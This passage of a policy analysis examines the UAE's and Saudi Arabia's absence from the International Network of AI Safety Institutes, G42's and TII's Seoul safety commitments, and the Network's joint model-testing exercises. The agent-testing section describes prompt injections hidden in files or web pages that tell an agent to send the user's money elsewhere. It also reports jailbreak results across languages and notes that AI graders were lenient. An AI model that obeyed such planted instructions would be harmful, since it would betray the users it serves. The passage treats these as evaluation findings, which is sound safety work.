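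The part of the declaration closest to the Network's work is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices "that all can access and adapt to their contexts". If it attracts good material, governments outside the Network could use it. But the governments only "recognize" its development, and nobody has to contribute. The declaration also mentions an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is a separate project for using AI in scientific research. Endorsing the declaration didn't bring either Gulf state closer to the Network that tests AI systems.

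An endorsement also indicates little about political alignment, since Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed the declaration along with the United States and all the other members of the Network.

### How well the signatures predict membership

The split at Seoul predicts who joined the Network much better than the list of signatories to any other summit text does. Eight of the ten countries in the leaders' group, along with the EU, got their own seats six months later. Of the 17 countries that agreed only to the Ministerial Statement, just Kenya got one.

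Explaining the Gulf states' absence therefore depends largely on explaining who was in the leaders' group in May 2024. As hosts, South Korea and the UK probably had a lot of influence over its membership, but there is no known public account of how they chose.

The ministers' list also shows that being outside the Network is common. Of the 27 countries on the list, nine have their own seats, and Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are represented through the EU. The other 14 have no seat of any kind, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, New Zealand, Israel and India. An explanation that applies only to Gulf monarchies would not account for most of these absences.

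This weakens the idea that political alignment decided membership. Gina Raimondo spoke of working with "like-minded partners", and Switzerland and New Zealand seem to fit that description as well as most founders. Being like-minded clearly wasn't enough for membership, though it may still have been necessary, which the summit texts can't rule out. A simpler possibility is that the organisers wanted a small group and started with the governments already working together.

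The Seoul Ministerial Statement may be useful to the two states despite its lack of follow-up. All ten members of the Network agreed to it, so each of them has told the UAE and Saudi Arabia that it plans to share best practices and evaluation data sets. The Network's own mission statement includes only a general intention to engage with other countries. If either government wanted a data set from the British or Singaporean institute, it could cite the Ministerial Statement without applying to join the Network. Britain or Singapore could still refuse, because they only have to share "as appropriate".

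## What G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute promised at Seoul

G42 and TII, the UAE's two best-known model builders, promised more about testing at Seoul than their government did. On 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, 16 AI companies and research bodies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises secured by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists both among the signatories, but no Saudi organisation.

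Kiril Evtimov, G42's group chief technology officer, spoke that day of committing to "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said that safety had to stay at the core of the technology and that TII was committed to open-sourcing its language models. When the signatories' safety frameworks were due nine months later, G42 had published its framework but TII hadn't.

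### What the signatories agreed to do

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The signatories promised to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
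3. Explain how they will find and apply mitigations that keep the risks within the thresholds, including security for the weights (the learned parameters) of unreleased models.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit in February 2025.

At the first step, companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The signatories also promised to be open with the public, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They should still share withheld details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as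 appropriate".

Neither passage requires a company to let anyone else test its models. In the last commitment, the signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models and frameworks. The text also does not specify exactly what a government should receive, or when. Belfield (2025) addressed that question in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, a few weeks before the frameworks were due.

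A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. An American signatory's home government has an institute in the Network, but G42 and TII are based in the UAE, which has no institute in the Network. Both could therefore keep every promise about sharing information without the British or American institute receiving anything. TII is also a government body, so telling its home government about a model is a weak outside check.

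The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, this definition may exclude everything G42 and TII build, but the text does not exempt signatories without a frontier model from the publication deadline.

### The missing Saudi signature

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* labels two of the original signatories as from the UAE and none as from Saudi Arabia. More organisations agreed to the commitments later, and the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated in February 2025 to add some of them.

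HUMAIN can't have been one of them, since Saudi Arabia launched it in May 2025. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models and tracks what developers promise. The additional names on METR's lists are Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax. There is no known record of HUMAIN signing since then.

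In May 2024, SDAIA, which was developing ALLaM, would have been the obvious Saudi candidate to sign. SDAIA is a government authority, but that alone didn't rule it out, since TII signed. It is unknown whether the organisers asked SDAIA. HUMAIN is now the more natural signatory, although its models are probably too small to count as frontier AI either.

### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. It covers two dangerous capabilities, which G42 describes as an initial list:

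- **Biological threats.** A model reaches the threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice. It also does so if it could help design novel weapons that would do substantially more damage.
- **Offensive cybersecurity.** A model reaches the threshold if it could automate powerful cyberattacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

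G42's summary mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible future additions. For now, this leaves out a danger that the UAE government named at Seoul, where ministers worried about models that could evade human oversight. Microsoft, which backs G42, covers advanced autonomy in its own framework.

G42 tests its models in two stages. It first runs preliminary evaluations on open-source and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model already found to be definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. It runs in-depth evaluations only if the preliminary ones can't rule out a dangerous capability.

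This is a sensible way for a developer of smaller models to save money, but it makes G42 dependent on the quality of other people's testing. The comparison could also mislead when a model specialises in one language. A model built for Arabic might do worse than a rival on an English benchmark and still give more useful help in Arabic. G42 seems aware of the general problem, but it says only that models made for a specific language, such as Arabic or Hindi, "may be tested in those languages".

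G42 also says in the framework that it will use prompt engineering, further training and tools to overcome a model's refusals and bring out its best performance, so that tests don't underestimate it. This practice, called capability elicitation, is close on paper to how a government institute would test.

What G42 must do next depends on two four-level scales. One covers misuse of a model G42 has deployed, including "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round its safeguards). The other covers theft of the model's weights or of sensitive data.

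| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures | No new measures; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups would be highly unlikely to get the weights |
| 3 | The model resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Security resists concerted attempts with support from state programmes |
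| 4 | The model resists concerted attempts with support from state programmes | Security resists concerted attempts with support from state programmes |

The top two levels of protection against theft are almost the same. The framework describes the third as strong enough to protect "model weights or key algorithmic secrets" from state-backed thieves, and the fourth as strong enough to protect the weights. G42's summary adds technical detail for the third level, such as encryption and access controls that require several people's approval, but lists only "maximum security measures" for the fourth.

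G42's framework requires it to restrict a model's deployment if it can't reach the necessary level of protection against misuse, and to pause development of the model's capabilities if it can't reach the necessary level of security. Restricting deployment is a weaker commitment than the Seoul promise not to deploy at all in the extreme case, though a restriction could amount to a full ban. G42 also says that once a model reaches a threshold, the company will update the framework to define a more advanced threshold, with protections such as those at level 3. This suggests that G42 has yet to define the thresholds that would trigger the protections in the upper half of its scales.

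A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. Its four members are G42's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. They review G42's most capable models, investigate reports of non-compliance, and refer serious cases to the executive leadership committee, which also approves changes to the framework.

The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that outside safety experts would contribute to G42's internal risk analysis. G42 also promised outside reviews, but has described them in two ways. In its press release, it promised annual external reviews "to ensure compliance". In the passage of the framework that METR quotes, the annual review assesses the framework itself, "to ensure adequacy", and compares G42's practices with industry standards. A reviewer could find the framework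 adequate without checking whether G42 had followed it. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised that an outside party would review, roughly once a year, whether it had followed its policy's main procedures.

G42 also promised annual transparency reports. Counting from the framework's publication, the first report and the first external review would have been due around February 2026, but it is unclear whether G42 has published either. The framework seems not to have changed. METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI last updated their frameworks but gives no such date for G42, and METR's December 2025 comparison doesn't mention a newer version. No revision is known from 2026.

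### TII's missing framework

In December 2025, METR's tracker listed TII as one of six organisations that agreed to the commitments and "have not yet published a safety framework". The others were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. No TII framework has appeared since. Mistral is based in France, a member of the Network, so the omission isn't limited to the Gulf or to countries outside the Network.

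TII might reasonably say that its models are too small to pose severe risks. That would make the missing framework less dangerous, but TII would still not have kept its promise. Other signatories in a similar position have written frameworks anyway. METR describes G42 and Magic as companies that hadn't yet trained and deployed frontier models, and both promised deeper testing once their models got close enough to need it. METR also offers an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers.

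TII also has a stronger reason than most developers to test before release, because it publishes its models' weights. As METR points out, safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer securely holds the weights. Once people have downloaded a Falcon model, TII can't monitor how they use it or take it back. G42's summary mentions open release only at the lowest security level.

Faisal Al Bannai, whose council oversees TII, has called for independent reviews. He could act on that call by having TII publish a framework that names an outside reviewer for the Falcon models.

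### How outsiders have graded them

METR checks twelve published frameworks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. G42's is one of six that have all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But METR records only whether a framework has a passage on each element, so a vague passage counts as much as a precise one.

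*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test, scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All of them received much lower marks, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42's score is somewhere in that range. The researchers think low scores may be natural in such a young field, and calculate that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere among its peers would reach 51%.

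Some of their criticisms fit G42 better than others. They complain that most companies use phrases like "may consider" about important decisions such as pausing development, but G42 says that development "must be paused". They also found that only Anthropic had documented a role resembling that of a dedicated executive risk officer, so they evidently didn't count G42's chief responsible AI officer.

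The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded all 16 original signatories shortly after the deadline. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* says that no signatory got more than a B-, six got an F, and ten hadn't publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. TII must have been among the ten, since it had published no framework. G42 got a B- at best.

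These grades have two weaknesses as evidence about G42. G42 says it developed its framework in collaboration with METR and with SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their work, so neither is a completely independent judge. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company's documented commitments may not reflect what it does, so G42's practices could be better or worse than its framework suggests.

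### Why a signature doesn't replace a seat

Whether a country's companies signed the Seoul commitments had little to do with whether its government joined the Network. By TechRepublic's country labels, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, Singapore and Kenya had no signatory in May 2024, yet all five became founding members. China had a signatory, Zhipu, but has no seat in the Network.

The commitments also bind no state. The UAE government made none of them, and they don't require it to check on G42 or to have staff who could understand what G42 sent them. Governments can give company frameworks legal force. Stelling and colleagues name two jurisdictions with rules that refer to such frameworks, the EU and California. The UAE wasn't on their list. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher,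 welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

Signing also does not give a company access to the Network's joint work, which belongs to government bodies. Companies can take part on behalf of a member, as some did for Australia in the third joint testing exercise. The UAE is not a member, so it cannot bring G42 in this way.

The Seoul commitments don't create a monitor or a complaints procedure, so each company largely judges its own compliance. At G42, four company executives decide whether a model complies. TII has no public standard for judging compliance.

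A defender of the two companies could reply that a framework creates demand for outside testing whether or not the UAE has a seat in the Network. G42 needs someone to carry out its annual review and experts to advise on its risk analysis, and it has already sought help from METR and SaferAI. The commitments also allow evaluations by any body that a company's home government deems appropriate, so the UAE could name the British institute as an evaluator for G42 or TII. The British would have to agree, but the UAE wouldn't have to join the Network first. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said at the summit that he hoped companies would build cooperative networks with the AI safety institute.

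This is a good answer for G42's own models. An outside evaluator with enough access could test them just as well without the UAE joining the network, and might do it sooner. But the framework doesn't cover other companies' models, and Al Bannai says the UAE relies on the best closed models as well as its own. An Emirati ministry that wanted to know whether an American model was safe to use would have to trust the developer, rely on another government's published results, or find its own testers.

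## The view that staying outside costs access to shared testing

A government can hire its own testers and download many of the benchmarks that the British institute uses. People who see staying outside the Network as a disadvantage argue that this isn't enough. Members run the same tests side by side, read each other's logs and find out who made a mistake, which a laboratory working alone in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can't do.

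The network's members have published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources that evaluations depend on, found none later than July 2025.

| | First exercise | Multilingual exercise | Exercise on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
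| Members taking part | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | All ten | All except the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two more for cybersecurity |
| Languages | Fourteen on one benchmark, mostly unnamed | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
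| Test items | Three public benchmarks, number of items not given | Up to 699 prompts per language; for cybersecurity, 40 tasks and 13,000 prompts | 156 tasks per language; for cybersecurity, 119 tasks |
| Scoring | Comparison with correct answers | An AI grader, checked by people | Two AI graders, checked by people; success rates for cybersecurity |
| Disagreement between AI graders and people | Not measured | Up to 18.9%, depending on language | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

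### Finding mistakes together

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts met weekly while they tested Llama 3.1 405B. One of their benchmarks was GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but the Singaporean team scored it at 89.9%, the British team at 94.8% and the American team at 96.4%.

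The teams shared their code and output logs to find out why, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024). Their software differed in how it picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. Once the teams fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

This is probably the best evidence for the view. The model and the questions were public and the testers were competent, but one team's score was still more than six points too low until it compared its work with other teams'. An Emirati laboratory working alone might have published 89.9%. It could catch some such errors by checking its scores against the developer's, but a new test, such as one in Arabic, has no earlier scores to check against.

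The teams also got different results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The difference came from how they prompted the model, not from a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.3% for the British team, 77.5% for the Singaporeans and 82.7% for the Americans. A government that saw only two of these scores couldn't tell whether one model was better or one team had put more work into its prompt.

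The exercise was small, and the members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably so easy that they could not distinguish between strong models. Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Arabic may well have been one of the fourteen, but the institutes name only those three.

### Do safeguards work in other languages?

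In the second exercise, the members tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They translated existing prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking into nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. For some languages, they translated only part of the set.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own open-source platform. Australia and Japan repeated them in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. A separate AI model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language then read the responses, and their judgement overrode the AI grader's where the two differed.

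*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that two models gave acceptable responses 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and no more than about 10 to 15% worse in any language. They were weakest at resisting jailbreak prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them.

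The AI grader disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the grader had accepted the response. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The grader accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user to go ahead.

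These figures come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. They are enough to show that a grader isn't equally reliable in every language, but small differences between languages may not be meaningful.

### Testing agents

In the third exercise's strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to somebody else. A few were easy to get wrong. For example, an agent might have to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

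Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Kenyan staff co-wrote the results, so Kenya took part even though it is not on the Australian list.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and a smaller, open one about 23%. These rates are much lower than the acceptability rates in the multilingual exercise, but that exercise used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using its tools badly, so a low pass rate doesn't only reflect dangerous behavior.

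The AI graders had more trouble judging agents than chatbots. One grader's verdicts differed from human judgments on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and when they erred, they were usually too lenient. For instance, they classed a task as innocent when it told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one.

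In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on 119 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect on success, and five attempts per task gave almost as much certainty as ten. Doubling the token budget barely helped, even though one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed tasks on Cybench, the harder of the two benchmarks. A new laboratory can now read this result for free instead of paying to discover it.

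The exercise also led to further work between members. Singapore and South Korea had seen that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so they jointly tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the two institutes combined the scenarios, agent software, tools and scoring criteria that each had developed. The UAE could propose a similar project to Singapore, but it would start without the shared experience that led to this one.

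### The missing Arabic tests

The multilingual exercise and the exercise on agents both left out Arabic. Both included Farsi, but its results can't replace Arabic ones because the two languages are unrelated, even though Farsi uses a form of the Arabic script.

Nobody could have predicted the results for the other languages in the multilingual exercise without testing them. Japanese has plenty of training data, but the AI grader disagreed with people most often in that language. Arabic might have done better or worse than any of the languages tested, so a Gulf ministry that used an AI grader to check a chatbot's Arabic responses would have to measure the grader's error rate itself, with its own annotators.

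It would also have to solve problems that members have already worked through in their own languages. The Canadian team that handled Cantonese had to choose a dialect, a form of writing and a target audience, and found that machine translation repeatedly produced Mandarin instead. It also judged the responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts about malicious use invalid. Arabic testers would have to choose between the formal written language and Gulf dialects, and a request that is legal in Canada might be illegal in Saudi Arabia.

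If the UAE or Saudi Arabia had been a member, Arabic would probably have been among the languages tested. Members chose languages that people at their institutes spoke fluently, and both exercises included Kiswahili, which Kenya handled. Arabic is more widely spoken, but no member had the same reason to propose it. An existing member with Arabic speakers on its staff could still have added it, since Telugu and Hindi were included without an Indian member and Canada covered Farsi.

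Getting a language onto the list doesn't give a member control over the test either. Adan and colleagues reviewed the public record of what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks, and the scoring used Singapore's framework.

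This evidence is limited, because some test runs may have gone undocumented, and Canada and Kenya may have preferred to let others run the tests. But it weakens the claim that members learn to test by testing together, since some of them may mostly have translated, written tasks and checked other people's results. If the UAE or Saudi Arabia had joined, it might have had the same role, but it would still have had some say over the Arabic prompts, which neither country has now.

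### What may circulate only among institutes

The exercises are public, so the most important thing outsiders miss may be material that the institutes don't publish. On 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by Network members. It argues that evaluators should be open by default, publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding details that would be dangerous or would spoil the test.

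The Canadians would hold back three kinds of material:

- **Hazardous test sets.** A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon may need questions with correct, detailed answers. Tests of cyberattacks have the same problem. Evaluators could share such a set after careful vetting, with recipients who have a legitimate need for it.
- **Jailbreak findings.** A full description of how testers got round a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for anyone who wants to misuse it.
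- **Unused test questions.** Developers may train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and then its score no longer shows how it would handle new ones. The Canadians suggest that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, should keep some questions private.

The Network's members have been named as an example of trustworthy parties who could receive jailbreak methods securely. If members do share this kind of material, outsiders miss information they can't get from any published guide. A ministry that tests only with public questions may be measuring how well a model has memorized them.

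But the Canadians describe what evaluators could do, and there is much less evidence of what members have done. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the clearest case, which comes from the cybersecurity strand of the multilingual exercise. France provided a benchmark that it had developed for internal use, and the UK ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the benchmark's 13,000 prompts. The members have also shared code, logs, translations and annotation guides.

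No comparable record is known of members using the Network to exchange biological or chemical test sets, jailbreak methods or unpublished results. They may well have done so without announcing it, since institutes have good reasons to keep such exchanges private. But this part of the loss is presumed, and a careful estimate should give it less weight than the French benchmark.

Members also have reasons to be cautious with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), a proposal from a researcher at King's College London, sorts information by how risky it would be to share with the whole Network. It proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and testing software by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities, because a leak could help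 someone misuse a model. Under this proposal, a new member would get the standards and software automatically but might never see the detailed methods.

The Canadians also don't reserve sensitive material for members. They list governments in general among the "trusted actors" who might receive it, so Britain could give the UAE a test set if it trusted the recipients to protect it. Regular meetings and joint projects would make that trust easier to build.

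### Who writes the guidance

Members also decide what counts as a good evaluation, and others may later follow their advice. When the Network launched, members agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. They also outlined a research agenda on AI-generated content. Government agencies and foundations committed more than $11 million to research in response, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

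The United States has been open about what it gains from the Network. NIST wrote that the practices members agreed on in February 2026 reflected many of its own institute's efforts, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. It added that the institute would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. The members' July 2026 guidance also builds on NIST's work.

Smaller members have contributed too. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, alongside the guidance, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about disclosure, and France's about what to prioritise when money and staff are short. A Gulf member could have pushed for Arabic examples, or for advice to governments that mostly buy foreign models. The February list recommends that evaluators consider different languages and cultures, but doesn't explain how.

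The guidance isn't binding, so this loss depends on how many people use it. If G42's external reviewers follow the Network's advice, they will judge its models by standards that no Emirati official helped to write. Industry has also shown early signs of interest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI developers' body, cites the Network's multilingual exercise. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A citation is weak evidence of influence, though, and developers may use only the parts they like.

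Outsiders can take some part in the drafting. NIST released its draft guide for public comment, so an Emirati or Saudi body could have suggested changes before it was final. The members also invited industry and civil society to their meetings in San Diego and Seoul. But outsiders comment on a draft after others have decided what it will cover.

### Pre-deployment access comes from developers

The main objection to this view is that joining the Network wouldn't give the two countries permission to test powerful models before release, which might be what a testing body wants most. Developers give that permission to individual institutes, and the Network can't grant it.

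The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported in 2024 that eight major developers had agreed at Bletchley in 2023 to let the British institute check their models before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access. In August 2024, the American institute announced an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The American and British governments had also signed a deal to share information and develop evaluations together. By November, both institutes had tested the same Anthropic model. Hersey (2024) distinguishes this work from the Network's own exercise in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*.

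The details of these agreements may have changed since 2024, but Wählisch points out that the British institute still needed each company's consent in 2026. Canada's institute also works by agreement, with a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere on safety research and testing, according to the Government of Canada's briefing note *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

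The joint exercises are also consistent with the objection. The members used openly available models in the first two. In the third, they also tested a closed model, but nothing in their account indicates that it was unreleased.

Members seem unlikely to hear early about each other's test results for unreleased models, though a defender of the view might cite this as a benefit of joining. Thurnherr says that the British and American institutes shouldn't, by default, share access to such models or the results of testing them with the Network. Companies might stop cooperating if they thought their secrets would spread to ten governments, and a leak could help a rival country catch up. She allows that the two institutes might still share such information with particular allies.

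Institutes can also cooperate closely without the Network. Before it existed, Britain and Canada, which both later joined, agreed to exchange staff, share computing resources and work together on testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

The objection is right about testing before release. The UAE would have to persuade an American developer to let it test an unreleased model whether or not it was a member. Membership might help a little if developers took it as a sign of competence, but there is no evidence yet that they do. The remaining disadvantages of staying outside don't depend on a developer's permission. Of these, the lack of Arabic in the second and third exercises is the best documented, and any disadvantage from missing restricted test sets is the least.

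## The view that the loss is small because the methods are published

The Network's members wrote their July 2026 guidance partly with other countries in mind, expecting governments "in the Network and outside of it" to need good measurement science. Anyone can download the guidance, along with much of the software that the British and Singaporean institutes use in their own tests. People who think the UAE and Saudi Arabia lose little can therefore argue that a competent laboratory in either country already has most of what the Network produces.

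### What the members have published

The shortest item is the statement of February 2026, which has eight points of agreement and five open questions. Some of the points are close to common sense, such as reporting each evaluation separately and making the main findings easy for a policymaker to follow. Others cover things a new team could easily get wrong. The members agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust the prompts and settings to match. They also agreed that, even when money is short, evaluators should read transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test, to look for mistakes.

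The open questions may be more useful to outsiders, because they show what the members hadn't settled. According to the UK AI Security Institute, participants at the San Diego meeting couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. By July, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each published an answer to one of the five questions.

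The July guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is more practical. (NAAIMES is the acronym of the Network's new name.) It covers existing tests that a computer grades, often using a second language model. Under the guidance, evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure, then survey the public benchmarks, read some of the questions, and check whether a benchmark is too easy or has probably leaked into the model's training data.

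The members also advise that, for a fair comparison, evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

Much of the rest is about catching errors. Evaluators should begin with small runs, keep full logs, and record the model version, the provider, the code and every setting. They should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This comparison might have caught the Singaporean team's low maths score in 2024.

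The guidance has large gaps, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The members don't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. They also leave out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. But they refer readers to other public documents for some of this, including a METR protocol for testing agents.

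The American draft partly overlaps with the Network's guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, called NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST wrote it for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. The first two parts cover choosing and running tests, and the third covers analysing and reporting the results, which the Network's guidance mentions only briefly. No final version is known, and the Network's members still cited the draft in July. They built their own guidance on it, so an outsider who read it in January had much of the material six months early.

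Small teams may get more from the advice of INESIA, the French institute, on what to do when time, computing power and expertise are limited. INESIA recommends that a team first ask which decision the test will inform and what result would change the next step, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. The July guidance called it an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise, and INESIA's advice partly answers it.

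Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) may suit the two states best, because it is about testing finished products. A product built on a model also has filters, company documents, tools and sometimes a memory, and any of these can fail. The piece gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy.

Its recommended process starts with the risks of the particular product. The evaluators then set up a realistic but isolated copy and write test cases that resemble what real users would ask. They check what the system achieves and the steps it takes. To set the pass mark, they can name failures that are never acceptable, or compare the system with an earlier version or with people doing the same job.

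An Emirati ministry could follow this process with an American model it had already bought, without asking the developer for pre-deployment access. The ministry would learn from the results whether its own service was safe to use, though it wouldn't learn everything the underlying model could do.

### The public software

The British institute, which publishes as AISI, released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024. A test in AISI's *Inspect* has three parts:

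1. A **dataset** contains the questions, along with either the right answers or instructions for grading.
2. A **solver** puts each question to the model. It can simply ask, or it can add prompts, hold a longer conversation or run an agent.
3. A **scorer** grades the final output by comparing text or by asking another model to judge it.

Inspect works with closed models over the internet and with models that a team hosts itself. A Saudi team with ALLaM's weights could test the model without sending anything abroad. AISI's *Framework for large language model evaluations* shows that the software has an MIT licence, so anyone may use and change it for free.

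A companion package contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Most of them need only half a gigabyte of free memory, according to *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the package's documentation, though some need up to 32 gigabytes. These figures don't include the much larger amount of memory needed to run a big model.

In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working practices around the software. It has five layers:

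- **Evaluate** is the testing framework itself.
- **Isolate** is about keeping dangerous tests away from other systems.
- **Connect** manages access to model providers and keeps track of costs.
- **Run** gives researchers machines, data and computing power.
- **Scale** is for hosting the largest open models.

AISI suggests that organisations use the five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI", and links to the code it has released.

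Singapore has comparable tools. *How to evaluate AI systems*, by the technology company NCS, describes two of them. AI Verify is a web interface for evaluating AI systems, and Project Moonshot runs benchmarks and tries to make language models fail. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also publishes a Starter Kit for testing applications, and the Singaporean institute adapted its process from that kit.

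### An example: testing an Arabic-capable model

In a hypothetical example, a small team in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh wants to know how much an Arabic-capable model with downloadable weights could help with cyberattacks. It has no contact with any Network member and uses only public material.

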